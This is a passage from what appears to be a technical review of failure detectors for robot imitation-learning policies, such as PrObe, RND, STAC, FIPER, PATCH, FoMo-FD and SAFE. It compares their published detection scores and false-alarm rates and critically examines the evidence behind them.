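| Close a drawer, NaiveDC | 0.09 | 0.913 | 0.840 (TaskEmbED) | 0.835 | 0.781 (DCTED) |
| Press a button, NaiveDC | 0.48 | 0.796 | 0.719 (DCTED) | 0.885 | 0.841 (DCTED) |
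| Put a mug in a bowl, SCAN | 0.29 | 0.801 | 0.748 (DCTED) | 0.807 | 0.710 (LSTMED) |
| Move a glass of water, DCT | 0.12 | 0.834 | 0.798 (TaskEmbED) | 0.796 | 0.697 (TaskEmbED) |
| Box a cube and shelve the box, NaiveDC | 0.91 | 0.845 | 0.602 (DCTED) | 0.990 | 0.968 (DCTED) |
| Close a drawer, SCAN | 0.12 | 0.698 | 0.787 (LSTMED) | 0.583 | 0.668 (LSTMED) |
| Close a drawer, DCT | 0.19 | 0.768 | 0.838 (SVDDED) | 0.744 | 0.704 (SVDDED) |
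| Tidy an object under a shelf, NaiveDC | 0.88 | 0.681 | 0.808 (TaskEmbED) | 0.965 | 0.979 (TaskEmbED) |
| Tidy an object under a shelf, DCT | 0.21 | 0.655 | 0.700 (LSTMED) | 0.591 | 0.635 (LSTMED) |
| Box a cube and shelve the box, DCT | 0.71 | 0.741 | 0.771 (LSTMED) | 0.944 | 0.955 (LSTMED) |

On the box task with NaiveDC, random alarms would score an AUPRC of about 0.91, so PrObe's 0.990 is a gain of only about 0.08. TaskEmbED reaches 0.938 there with an AUROC of only 0.322. PrObe improves on random alarms by much more on the drawer task, also with NaiveDC, where its AUPRC is 0.835.

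PrObe still has the best AUROC on the box task, at 0.845. This is 40% above the next best score, the largest such gain among the 21 pairs.

Some of the other wins are too small to mean much. On the shelf task with SCAN, PrObe's AUROC is 0.676 and LSTMED's is 0.673. With 167 failures and 333 successes, the sampling error of each score is about 0.026 by a standard approximation, roughly ten times the difference. At least four of PrObe's 15 AUROC wins are by less than 0.02. Yeh and colleagues also trained each detector only once for this table, because producing all the results takes over 150 hours.

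The mug-and-bowl experiment was repeated with five random seeds, which determine a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. PrObe had the highest average scores with all three policies, and its scores varied least between runs, so its lead on that task is unlikely to be due to a lucky training run.

### Where PrObe falls behind

PrObe's results are uneven across policies, though Yeh and colleagues conclude that it is robust across them. Of seven tasks, it has the best AUROC on six with NaiveDC and six with SCAN, but only three with DCT. It has the best AUPRC on five tasks with DCT.

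LSTMED has the highest AUROC in four of the six pairs where PrObe does not. Three of the four involve DCT, on the shelf, box and factory tasks. On the factory task, PrObe scores 0.767 and LSTMED 0.793. Yeh and colleagues explain the shelf result by saying that some errors happen at a predictable moment, such as the end of a rollout. LSTMED can recognise these errors without the demonstrations, while PrObe has to use a task embedding that adds little.

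DCT may especially favour LSTMED because DCT behaves consistently. It had the smallest spread in success between rooms on both the shelf and factory tasks. A policy that behaves similarly everywhere probably also makes its errors at similar times, though Yeh and colleagues do not test this. If this timing explains LSTMED's advantage, the advantage could disappear with a robot that works at a different pace.

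LSTMED does far worse on the button task, where its AUROC is 0.377 with NaiveDC, 0.489 with DCT and 0.407 with SCAN. These scores are below 0.5, which means it tends to rank successes above failures. PrObe and DCTED, which use both the history and the demonstrations, score at least 0.719 with every policy. The demonstrations may help by showing how far down a fully pressed button goes. They aren't needed to identify the target, because the scene has only one button.

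PrObe's other weakness is detecting an almost-closed drawer. With SCAN, its AUROC is 0.698, against 0.787 for LSTMED. With DCT, it is 0.768, against 0.838 for SVDDED. According to Yeh and colleagues, a small gap does not change the pattern flow enough for PrObe to recognise it. The policy's encoder may be partly responsible. The policy stopped pushing at that point, which suggests that its features barely distinguish a closed drawer from one with a small gap, and PrObe can only detect differences that are present in those features.

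SVDDED's lead with DCT on the drawer task is surprising, because its AUROC with SCAN on the same task is 0.408, which is worse than chance. Nothing in its method explains the difference, and a company could not rely on such a detector.

### The features or the network?

PrObe differs from the other methods in both its input and its design, so a higher score could come from either. The closest comparison is DCTED, which also receives the history and the demonstrations but uses its own encoder rather than the policy's features. PrObe has a higher AUROC than DCTED in 19 of the 21 pairs. But DCTED's design also differs, since it is a transformer without PrObe's gate, sparsity loss or temporal loss.

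Ablations suggest that PrObe's design matters a good deal. For SCAN on the mug-and-bowl task, Yeh and colleagues replaced the pattern extractor with an ordinary linear layer and normalisation, and left out the two extra losses. This version still received the policy's features but scored clearly lower, and restoring the pattern extractor gave the largest improvement. Access to the features is therefore not enough, at least for this policy and task. The ablations don't show how much the features add, because every version uses them. Measuring that would require an experiment that gave PrObe's design its own image encoder.

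Yeh and colleagues also used t-SNE to plot the internal vectors of PrObe, TaskEmbED and LSTMED for the same 20 rollouts. This technique places vectors on a flat map so that similar ones tend to be neighbours. PrObe's map groups frames by task progress and type of failure, while the other two maps are scattered. This fits the idea that PrObe has found patterns in the features, but a tidier map is also partly expected because PrObe, unlike the other two, has a temporal loss that trains it to group frames by label and time.

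A policy's features can apparently separate its failures from its successes even when it rarely succeeds, so PrObe can still detect errors in a poor policy. NaiveDC completed the box task in only 9% of attempts, yet PrObe's AUROC there was 0.845. With DCT, which completed the shelf task in 79% of attempts, PrObe's AUROC was lower, at 0.655, though the tasks differ in other ways too. One possible explanation is that a poor policy's encoder represents the scene well and the error arises later, in the task embedding or the actor.

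The scores do not show whether PrObe can detect a wrong choice of bowl, because they combine every kind of failure in a task. A detector could score 0.80 on the mug-and-bowl task by recognising nearly all the missed grasps but few of the wrong bowls. Separate scores for each type of error would also test whether PrObe fails when the task embedding caused the policy's error.

### Flawed demonstrations and a moved camera

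An owner will not always demonstrate a task perfectly. Yeh and colleagues tested the detectors with the same flawed demonstrations of the button task that they gave the policies. A detector that uses the demonstrations as its standard might treat a missed first press as normal.

The table gives failure rates and AUPRC with five good demonstrations and, after the arrow, with five flawed ones.

| Policy | Failure rate | PrObe | DCTED | LSTMED |
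|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaiveDC | 0.481 → 0.483 | 0.885 → 0.893 | 0.841 → 0.845 | 0.705 → 0.704 |
| DCT | 0.194 → 0.228 | 0.747 → 0.759 | 0.573 → 0.534 | 0.447 → 0.472 |
| SCAN | 0.244 → 0.303 | 0.751 → 0.775 | 0.676 → 0.714 | 0.449 → 0.510 |

Yeh and colleagues reason that a detector unaffected by flaws in the demonstrations should score higher when the demonstrations are flawed, because the policy fails more often and there are more errors to find. They also tried a mixture of three good and two flawed demonstrations, and they point out that only PrObe's score rises in all six comparisons.

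That distinction is slight. LSTMED's score rises in five of the six comparisons and falls by 0.0007 in the other, and TaskEmbED misses the distinction by 0.0004. LSTMED never receives the demonstrations, so its scores can change only because the policy's rollouts changed. LSTMED still gains more than PrObe with DCT and SCAN.

PrObe's AUPRC rises by 0.011 with DCT and 0.025 with SCAN, but the AUPRC of random alarms would rise more, by 0.033 and 0.058. The test therefore gives no evidence that flawed demonstrations improve PrObe. It does suggest that they don't measurably harm PrObe, while DCTED's score falls with DCT.

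The camera test supports the same conclusion. The slight camera movement barely affected the policy's success rate on the button task, and it lowered PrObe's AUROC from 0.750 to 0.723. A larger movement would be a harder test because it could make the encoder that PrObe shares with the policy unreliable.

### How quickly the score rises

Yeh and colleagues plotted the detectors' scores frame by frame for the hand-labelled subset of SCAN's mug-and-bowl rollouts. In the successful attempt they show, the scores of PrObe and LSTMED stay low throughout, while those of the other three rise although nothing is wrong. In the failed attempt, PrObe's score jumps fewer than five frames after the error begins. The other detectors react too early or too late.

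Yeh and colleagues say that this pattern is common and that they did not pick the examples to make PrObe look good. But one successful and one failed attempt are too few to establish the average delay or how often PrObe takes much longer.

They attribute the delay to the pattern flow, which needs several frames to change enough. A simple memory shows why. Suppose it keeps 80% of its content at each frame and takes the other 20% from the new frame. After $n$ frames of an error, the share of the memory that reflects the error is

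$$1 - 0.8^n,$$

which is 20% after one frame, 49% after three and 67% after five. An LSTM learns how much to keep and can vary it from frame to frame, so a trained one may react faster or slower. A memory that changes quickly also responds more to a single odd frame, such as a shadow crossing the table, and so risks more false alarms.

This delay explains why PrObe missed the mug that fell off the table. Yeh and colleagues name a faster-responding pattern flow as a goal for future work, but even a perfect memory could not have helped before the features changed.

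### Outside the simulator

The evidence for PrObe comes entirely from simulation. Yeh and colleagues say they did not use real robots because the experiments would be expensive and dangerous, few-shot policies still struggle with complex real tasks, and PrObe itself has room for improvement. The policy's encoder was also trained on simulated images, so moving to a real camera would change the input to both the policy and the detector.

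The main scores also come from recordings. An LSTM uses only past frames, so it should produce the same scores live. The scores don't measure computation time or the consequences of acting on an alarm. Yeh and colleagues examined those consequences only in a small pilot on the button task, in which the detectors ran live and an alarm sent the arm back to a safe position.

Only one of the 21 task-policy pairs has frame-by-frame labels from novel environments, so the timing of PrObe's alarms on the other 20 is unknown.

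Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) object in *SAFE* that researchers have trained and tested earlier failure detectors on only one or a few tasks, while general-purpose robot policies need detectors that also work on tasks outside the detectors' training. The objection applies to PrObe as Yeh and colleagues tested it, because they trained it separately for each task. If the owner switches from mugs to a chore that the company never practised, the policy still has demonstrations to follow, but the company has no PrObe trained to detect errors in that chore.

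## Detectors trained only on successful behaviour

PrObe learns from failures as well as successes, so a company that wants to add a task must first make a robot fail at it in many rooms. Other detectors avoid this work by learning what successful attempts look like and treating any departure from them as a likely error. The demonstrations that trained the policy are already successes, so little extra data is needed, and nobody has to predict how the robot will fail. Failures are hard to predict even for a simple task. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows six ways one policy failed to put a square nut on a peg. It dropped the nut early or late, never picked it up, or left it on the peg at one of three wrong tilts.

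This kind of detector scores how much each moment of an attempt differs from the successful attempts it was trained on, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers set the threshold using further successful attempts, for example so that 95% of them never cross it. About one in twenty successful attempts should then cause a false alarm, provided that new attempts resemble the old ones. Attempts in the owner's kitchen do not resemble the old ones, so a high score there may reflect only the change of environment.

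*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tested three such detectors in a simulation where two mobile robots close a box. Each detector used a different image encoder to compare image features from the current attempt with those from past successes. With familiar boxes, the detectors raised no alarm in at least 95% of successful attempts. When the size and proportions of the box were changed, the policy still succeeded 41% of the time, but all three detectors raised an alarm in every attempt, so the alarms no longer distinguished failures from successes. The detectors' accuracy over both settings together was 78% or 79%, which obscures this problem.

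The same approach did well on a different task, pushing a T-shaped block into place. Agia and colleagues attribute its success to unfamiliar scenes happening to coincide with failures in that task.

### Rebuilding the image

One of the older scores uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short vector and then tries to rebuild the input from it. An autoencoder trained on successful attempts gets good at rebuilding scenes like those and tends to rebuild others badly. The score is the reconstruction error,

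$$\epsilon_t = \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2,$$

where $x_t$ describes the current scene and $\hat{x}_t$ is the network's reconstruction.

In 2021, Wong and colleagues built a detector trained only on successful behaviour for a simulated mobile robot that carries a bowl around a kitchen. At the first alarm, the robot moved its arm to a default pose and tried again. If this did not reduce the error, or if the alarms continued, the attempt ended. When trained on an expert's demonstrations, the detector had precision and recall above 85% on all five tasks. With demonstrations from less practised operators, recall fell as low as 44%, probably because those operators had wandered through more of the kitchen, which made more states look normal.

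Wong and colleagues also ran a few-shot test similar to the owner's situation. They swapped the positions of the dishwasher, dresser and sink, and fine-tuned both the policy and the detector on just over 20 demonstrations per task in the new layout. Precision stayed between 78% and 99%, and they conclude that the detector can adapt to such changes.

But the policy now failed in 60% to 98% of attempts, so even random alarms would have had a precision in that range. The false alarm rate is more informative and can be estimated from the published averages.

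| Task | Failure rate, new layout | Precision, new layout | False alarm rate, old layout | False alarm rate, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear table to dishwasher | 87% | 91% | 7% | 60% |
| Clear table to sink | 76% | 81% | 2% | 74% |
| Set table from dresser | 91% | 98% | 0% | 14% |
| Set table from dishwasher | 60% | 78% | 13% | 42% |
| Unload dishwasher to dresser | 98% | 99% | 29% | 49% |

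The last figure is weak evidence because it rests on about two successful attempts. The others still show that the detector interrupted far more good work after the furniture moved, even though it had trained on the new layout. When it was allowed to intervene, the policy's success rate at setting the table from the dishwasher fell from 40% to 24%.

### Distance to past frames

A simpler method stores a summary of past successes and measures how far the current frame is from it. SVDDED uses a single average, which mixes the stages of the task together. PCA-kmeans, Xu and colleagues' name for a method adapted from work by Liu and colleagues, keeps 64 averages.

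It takes the policy's features for every training frame and applies principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the features vary most. It then sorts the frames into 64 clusters of similar ones and stores their centres $c_1, \dots, c_{64}$. During an attempt the score is the distance to the nearest centre,

$$s_t = \min_k \lVert P f(o_t) - c_k \rVert_2,$$

where $f$ is the policy's encoder and $P$ the projection onto those directions. The reach and the placement can now each have a cluster of their own. Like TaskEmbED, however, PCA-kmeans scores each frame without its history, so an empty gripper opening over a bowl may score much like one that has just released the mug.

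Römer, Kobras and colleagues tested PCA-kmeans on five tasks in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), with changes such as blocks of new sizes or a chair in a new starting position. On average, it raised a false alarm in 76% of successful attempts. On the chair task, which used a real robot, its balanced accuracy was 0.50 and its alarms came at the very start, as would be expected if it flagged every attempt immediately.

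### Imitating a random network

Random network distillation (RND) replaces stored frames with a prediction problem. Researchers first used it in reinforcement learning, to reward a program for exploring places it had not seen. It needs two networks. The target network $g$ has random weights that never change, and the predictor $f_\theta$ learns to reproduce the target's output on data from successful attempts. The score is the remaining difference,

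$$s_t = \lVert f_\theta(x_t) - g(x_t) \rVert_2.$$

The target's output is arbitrary, but it is useful because the predictor can match it only where training has corrected the predictor's errors. Suppose the target maps a frame of the gripper holding the mug to $(0.7, -1.2)$. After training, the predictor might output $(0.69, -1.18)$, a difference of about 0.02. For a frame of an unfamiliar countertop, the target might output $(-0.4, 0.9)$ and the predictor $(0.3, 0.1)$, a difference of about 1.06.

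The input $x_t$ is a design choice. Xu and colleagues use the observation together with the robot's planned actions, so that a strange plan in an ordinary scene can also raise the score. Römer and colleagues use only the observation features produced by the policy's encoder, because oddities in these features should be more closely tied to failure than oddities in the raw image. This choice also lets them train on as few as ten successful attempts for a real task.

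### From observations to noise

Xu and colleagues propose a score of their own, logpZO. It uses flow matching, a way of training a network to turn one kind of data into another by moving it along a path in small steps. Here the path leads from an observation $O$, made up of image features and the robot's joint and gripper readings, to a vector $Z$ of random noise drawn from a standard normal distribution. A point part of the way along is

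$$O[s] = O + s(Z - O), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1,$$

and the network learns to predict the direction of travel, $f_\theta(O[s], s) \approx Z - O$, from successful attempts alone. For a new observation, the detector takes the whole journey in one step and measures where it lands:

$$Z_O = O + f_\theta(O, 0), \qquad \text{score} = \lVert Z_O \rVert_2^2.$$

A familiar observation should land near zero, where the noise is dense, and an unfamiliar one should land far out. The name refers to the log-probability of the landing point, which falls as the point's squared distance from zero grows. Xu and colleagues also tried estimating the probability of the observation itself. This requires adding up a quantity along the whole path, and that quantity is hard to estimate when observations consist of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

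The one-step shortcut makes the score simpler than this reasoning suggests. In standard flow matching, the noise is independent of the observation and averages zero, so the best prediction of $Z - O$ at $s = 0$ is $-O$. A well-trained network therefore sends every familiar observation almost exactly to zero, and the score measures how far from zero it sends an unfamiliar one. In practice, logpZO is similar to the reconstruction error, and there is little reason to expect it to be unaffected by new wallpaper.

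### FAIL-Detect's results

In FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues combine a score like these with a threshold that varies during the attempt. They compared logpZO, RND and several other scores on four simulated tasks: putting the nut on its peg, moving a can, assembling a frame for hanging a tool, and passing a hammer between two arms. To create unfamiliar conditions, they raised the camera by 10 cm partway through the attempt, as if someone had bumped it. On a real two-armed robot, they tested folding a towel and cleaning up a spill.

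The best balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages use whichever score did best in each test, so an engineer who had to pick one in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy. logpZO would have been the safest pick, since it was among the top three in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation and 9 of 12 on the real robot. RND was close behind, placing in the top three in 10 and 8 of them, respectively. The real-robot comparisons used at most 50 attempts per setting, compared with 1,000 or 2,000 for most of the simulated ones.

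The real robot faced a harder test than a bumped camera in a simulator. The towel started out crumpled next to an unfamiliar blue spatula, or the cleaning towel was green instead of white or grey. With thresholds set in the original conditions, most of the scores flagged the majority of attempts, and some flagged nearly every success. Xu and colleagues point out that even the successes were often slow and jerky in these conditions, and suggest that perhaps they should count as failures, though an owner might still count a folded towel as a success.

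They also report that the learned scores sometimes followed simple information about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, more than the camera image. This can help in a new kitchen, because the wallpaper doesn't affect the gripper reading. It also fits one of their examples, in which the score jumped as the nut slipped out of the gripper. But the reading is the same whether the gripper releases the mug over the right bowl or the wrong one, so a score that mostly follows it would not reveal the mistake.

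### Comparing successive plans

Unlike the detectors so far, which look mainly at the scene, STAC, by Agia and colleagues, looks only at the policy's planned actions. It applies to policies whose action chunks overlap. For example, π0 executes 5 of its 50 predicted actions, then predicts the other 45 again in its next chunk. The two predictions should roughly agree if the robot is in control of the task. A switch from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right may mean that something is wrong.

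One disagreement proves little, because these policies choose actions partly at random and there may be several good ways to do a task. STAC therefore samples a whole batch of chunks each time and compares the two distributions of overlapping actions, not two individual plans. It adds up the differences as the attempt goes on:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat{D}\left(\bar{\pi}_{ik},\, \tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k}\right).$$

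Here $k$ is the number of actions the robot executes before planning again, $j$ the number of times it has replanned, $\bar{\pi}_{ik}$ the earlier prediction for the overlapping steps, $\tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k}$ the later one, and $\hat{D}$ a statistical distance that the detector estimates from the samples. Because the detector sums these distances, slight but constant jitter can eventually trigger an alarm.

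In the box-closing test with unfamiliar boxes, STAC caught 99% of the failures and gave false alarms in 7% of the successes, whereas the image-based detectors flagged every run. This is good evidence that a detector can tolerate a new object if it does not rely on the object's appearance. On a real robot pushing a chair, STAC caught eight of ten failures and gave one false alarm in ten successes.

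STAC often misses failures in which the policy is consistently wrong. In tests where most failures were of this kind, with the robot stalling or drifting off while its predictions stayed consistent, STAC caught only 44% of failures. A policy that infers the wrong goal from the demonstrations and steadily carries the mug to the wrong bowl would also fail this way. Agia and colleagues give a similar example, a robot confidently placing an object in the wrong location, and add a vision-language model to catch such cases. STAC also needs overlapping predictions, so it cannot monitor a policy like OpenVLA that predicts one action at a time.

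Agia and colleagues describe the computation STAC needs as negligible, but Xu and colleagues, who sampled 256 chunks per step, measured 1.45 seconds per score on a workstation graphics card. logpZO took 0.033 to 0.04 seconds. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels 36 cm before STAC returns a score and 1 cm before logpZO does. Xu and colleagues left STAC out of their real-robot tests because of this delay.

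The running total also delays the alarm. In tests by Xu and colleagues, STAC usually raised the alarm after an average successful attempt would have finished. Römer and colleagues found that summing scores over the whole attempt identifies failures mostly because they last longer. Summing only the scores from the most recent steps gave earlier warnings.

### Two conditions for an alarm

Unfamiliar scenes can cause false alarms, and an action-based detector can miss confident mistakes, so it seems natural to combine evidence from observations and actions. FIPER, by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only when recent observations look unfamiliar and the policy is also uncertain about its actions. They argue that a policy can often handle a new scene and may be briefly uncertain during a successful attempt, but that unfamiliarity and uncertainty together usually indicate a problem.

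RND supplies the first condition. For the second, FIPER samples a batch of action chunks and records where each would put the gripper at each future step. It divides the space around the robot into small cells and counts how many samples land in each. With $p_c$ for the share of samples in cell $c$, the uncertainty at that step is the entropy

$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

and the total over all steps in the chunk is the action-chunk entropy (ACE).

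Entropy distinguishes a policy with a few good plans from one with none. Suppose a policy has two good plans for passing an obstacle, so half its samples go to one cell on the left and half to one cell on the right. The samples are far apart, so their variance is high, but their entropy is only 1 bit. If a policy with no good plan scatters its samples evenly over 16 cells in between, the variance may be lower, but the entropy is 4 bits.

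FIPER sums each score over a short window of recent steps, so a single odd frame has little effect. The table gives averages over the five tasks. The alarm time is measured only for failures that the detector caught, as a share of the maximum length of an attempt.

| Detector | Evidence | Balanced accuracy | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | Observations | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| RND | Observations | 0.67 | 0.18 |
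| logpZO | Observations | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| STAC | Actions | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| ACE | Actions | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| FIPER | Both | 0.78 | 0.30 |

PCA-kmeans raises early alarms because it flags almost everything. Most of FIPER's accuracy comes from ACE, and the observation check adds 0.04. FIPER's advantage also varies by task. It scored 0.96 on the chair task but 0.66 on block sorting, where logpZO scored 0.67. Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type to get the best results on these same tasks, so all the figures probably overstate performance slightly.

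To test whether FIPER can tell harmless novelty from failure, Römer and colleagues compared successes in changed conditions with failures in familiar ones. A detector that responds only to novelty would score the successes higher. Both of FIPER's scores were clearly higher on average for the failures. However, FIPER flagged 35% of successes while catching 92% of failures. Requiring only one of its two alarm conditions would have caught every failure but flagged 95% of successes. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 16% of successes but caught only 72% of failures.

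These tests changed the shape, size or position of objects. A new kitchen changes the whole image, so every frame might count as unfamiliar. The first condition would then always hold, and FIPER would reduce to ACE alone. FIPER also misses a policy that reaches for the wrong bowl with high confidence, because the policy's low entropy prevents an alarm however unfamiliar the scene looks.

### Predicting what the camera should see next

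Some detectors from 2026 check whether the scene is changing as expected, rather than whether it looks familiar. They use a world model, a network trained to predict what the cameras will record if the robot carries out its planned actions. The score is high when the actual image differs greatly from the prediction. A new tablecloth is present both before and after the movement, so in principle it need not raise the score.

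PATCH, by Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *PATCH*, applies this to obstacles in the robot's way. It divides the view from a camera above the table into patches and encodes each as a short vector. For each number in the vector, the network predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the surprise is the negative log-likelihood of the observed value $z$,

$$-\log \mathcal{N}(z; \mu, \sigma^2) = \frac{(z-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma + \frac{1}{2}\log 2\pi,$$

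which PATCH averages over the vector. If the prediction is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, an observed value of 3 gives a surprise of 5.4. With a standard deviation of 3 it gives only 2.5, so patches that are hard to predict get more leeway.

PATCH then discards most of the surprises. It ignores patches where the robot's own arm causes the surprise, and keeps only those that lie along the gripper's path under the current action chunk and stay surprising for several frames. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 400 short recordings of two real robot arms, one folding a towel and one putting a cup on a rack. The first three columns of results show false alarms.

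| Detector | Normal work | Clutter outside the path | Brief obstruction | Lasting obstruction caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 1% | 78% | 90% | 99% |
| RND on actions | 2% | 8% | 20% | 32% |
| Version of FIPER | 3% | 26% | 39% | 86% |
| PATCH | 5% | 4% | 7% | 97% |

PATCH had a balanced accuracy of 0.96, followed by the version of FIPER at 0.82. The other three detectors in the table also used recordings of undisturbed work to set their thresholds, which PATCH did not need. PATCH's filters have different effects. Without any of them, a similar detector raised false alarms for 97% of brief obstructions. Limiting it to the gripper's path hardly changed that figure but cut false alarms from clutter from 12% to 4%. Predicting the effect of the robot's actions reduced false alarms for brief obstructions to 31%, and the remaining filters reduced them to 7%.

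Zhou and colleagues also let the detectors control when the robot paused. PATCH signalled correctly in 18 of 20 trials, and the robot finished its task in 17. The version of FIPER signalled correctly in 16 trials, but the robot finished in only 6, mostly because the detector could not detect when the obstacle had gone. PATCH takes 18 milliseconds per frame, which is fast enough for a robot that acts 30 times a second.

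In a further demonstration, PATCH ignored a new mat and added clutter, and reacted when an unfamiliar piece of foam entered the gripper's path. This is encouraging for use in new places, but the demonstration did not include success rates. PATCH also depends on a fixed camera calibrated to the robot, which would be awkward for a mobile home robot. It detects obstacles rather than the policy's own mistakes, so it would miss an unobstructed arm carrying a mug to the wrong bowl.

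A surgical detector called FoMo-FD covers a wider range of failures. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, trained it on successful demonstrations of four tasks, such as picking up a needle and pulling back tissue. Two tasks were simulated and two used a real surgical robot with synthetic tissue. The detector takes four steps of image history and the next four commanded actions as context $c$, and learns a flow from noise to the image features at the end of those four actions. To score what actually happened, it starts from the observed features and runs the flow backwards:

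$$\frac{dx_\tau}{d\tau} = F(x_\tau, \tau, c), \qquad x_1 = z_t, \qquad r_t = \lVert x_0 \rVert_2^2.$$

If $z_t$ is a plausible result of those actions in that scene, $x_0$ looks like ordinary noise; otherwise it is far from zero. This is the same idea as in logpZO, except that the model conditions on what came before the observation.

With a camera on the robot's wrist, FoMo-FD caught 95.6% of 320 failures and gave false alarms in 2.5% of 80 successes. An adapted logpZO caught 61.9% with the same share of false alarms, and an adapted ACE caught 29.4% with no false alarms. When Huang and colleagues made the arm drift sideways in a task of placing a ring over a post, FoMo-FD caught all 20 failures and logpZO caught none. Presumably each image looked normal and only the change between images was wrong. Removing the commanded actions from FoMo-FD's context lowered its detection rate to 83.4%.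 Alarms came on average 0.98 seconds after the failure began.

FoMo-FD's advantage depended on the camera. With a fixed camera, it caught 46.2% of failures, about the same as the adapted logpZO (47.2%). Huang and colleagues deliberately caused most of the failures, and the wrist-camera version did better on those (98.7%) than on the 90 that the policy produced by itself (87.8%).

One result suggests that prediction makes a detector less sensitive to novelty. Of 20 failed attempts in which the needle started in an unfamiliar position, logpZO flagged 19 from the fixed camera and FoMo-FD flagged only 3. Huang and colleagues suggest that an abnormal history weakens FoMo-FD's score, because the model predicts the next image from images that are already strange. Lower sensitivity would be a drawback here but might reduce false alarms in a new kitchen. Huang and colleagues did not test FoMo-FD on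 successful attempts in new surroundings, so its low false alarm rate applies only to the rooms and tissue models it trained on.

### Whose successes?

A company could try to remove the novelty by training the detector on successes from the owner's kitchen. Römer and colleagues needed only ten successful attempts by the robot for each real task, and Huang and colleagues set their thresholds with only nineteen. But the owner has supplied five demonstrations, and the robot has not yet succeeded at anything there. If the owner demonstrated with bare hands, every frame showing a gripper would be unfamiliar to a detector trained on those recordings. Recordings of the owner guiding the robot's arm would at least show the robot itself in that kitchen.

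Training in the kitchen would also show the detector which outcome counts as success there, which more data from the company's rooms cannot do. These studies mostly trained a separate policy for each task with a fixed goal, so successful attempts always ended much the same way. The few-shot robot practised with both bowls, so a detector trained on all its successes without seeing the demonstrations would classify a mug in either bowl as normal.

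## Detectors that read the internal features of general-purpose policies

A detector for a large vision-language-action model, like the one for the owner's kitchen robot, may have to judge a task with no recorded successes or failures, because the user can type a new instruction. Gu and colleagues report that, in evaluations available in 2025, such models succeeded in 80–90% of attempts at tasks from their training but 30–60% of attempts at new ones. A detector that treated every unfamiliar task as a failure would therefore interrupt the 30–60% of attempts at new tasks that would have succeeded.

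Newer figures give no sign that the problem has gone away, though they measure somewhat different things. In the 2026 tests described earlier, Zhou and colleagues found an even steeper drop on new tasks. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the model GR00T-N1.7 failed in 1,258 of 2,180 attempts on LIBERO-X, a benchmark with several levels of departure from familiar conditions.

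### SAFE

SAFE (Gu et al., NeurIPS 2025) is a single detector for all of a policy's tasks. Like PrObe, it takes the policy's internal features as input, in this case the vectors from the final layer, just before the policy turns them into actions. Each step has several such vectors, so SAFE combines them into one vector $e_t$ by averaging them or keeping only the first or last, whichever worked best on the training tasks.

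The training data are successful and failed rollouts of several tasks, with one label for each whole rollout. Nobody has to mark when the failure began. Gu and colleagues tried two small networks. SAFE-MLP scores each step separately with a two-layer network $g$ and adds up the results:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau)).$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the score at step $t$ cannot exceed $t$. For a rollout of $T$ steps, the loss pushes the score towards that maximum if the attempt failed and towards zero if it succeeded:

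$$\ell_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{cases} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (t - s_t) & \text{after a failure,} \\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t & \text{after a success.} \end{cases}$$

SAFE-LSTM instead passes the vectors through a recurrent network, which outputs a score $s_t$ between 0 and 1 at each step $t$. It uses the same binary cross-entropy loss as PrObe, but applies the rollout's label to every step. Each step adds $-\ln s_t$ to the loss if the rollout failed and $-\ln(1-s_t)$ if it succeeded.

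Both losses treat the correct beginning of a failed attempt as failure. For SAFE-MLP the effect is stronger than it looks. Writing $\sigma_\tau$ for the term that step $\tau$ adds to the score, the loss for a failed rollout of $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(t - s_t) = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T}(T-\tau+1)(1-\sigma_\tau),$$

so the first step counts $T$ times as much as the last. If a 100-step rollout goes wrong at step 61, the 60 correct steps before it carry 84% of the weight. Similar-looking steps from successful rollouts push the other way, and the network is left to find whatever distinguishes the beginnings of failed attempts from those of successful ones.

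The internal features these detectors read can include signs that a scene is difficult. With the policy π0-FAST in simulation, SAFE-MLP flagged about 40% of failures after the first step, when the robot had hardly moved. A warning that early can be useful, but it predicts that the attempt will fail rather than detecting an error.

Gu and colleagues expect one detector to work across tasks because of a pattern they call the failure zone. They used t-SNE to map the features of π0-FAST on ten simulated tasks. The features of failing attempts gathered in one region whatever the task, while those of successful attempts stayed outside it. In one example, the features moved into the zone when the robot dropped a pot.

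The zone may reflect similar symptoms more than failure in general. When π0-FAST fails in this simulator, its actions typically become unstable and the arm moves into odd poses outside the camera's view, and this looks much the same in every task. OpenVLA more often freezes or trembles partway through, and its failures form small scattered clusters. On a real robot, successes and failures overlapped on the map. A robot that smoothly moves a mug to the wrong bowl shows none of these symptoms, even though it has failed the task.

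### Scores on seen and unseen tasks

Gu and colleagues ran four tests in simulation. Three used LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks, and tested one policy each: OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0. These tests had 50 rollouts per task and held three tasks out of the detector's training. The fourth tested a reproduction of π0 in SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates real robot recordings, and held out one of four tasks for each of two robots.

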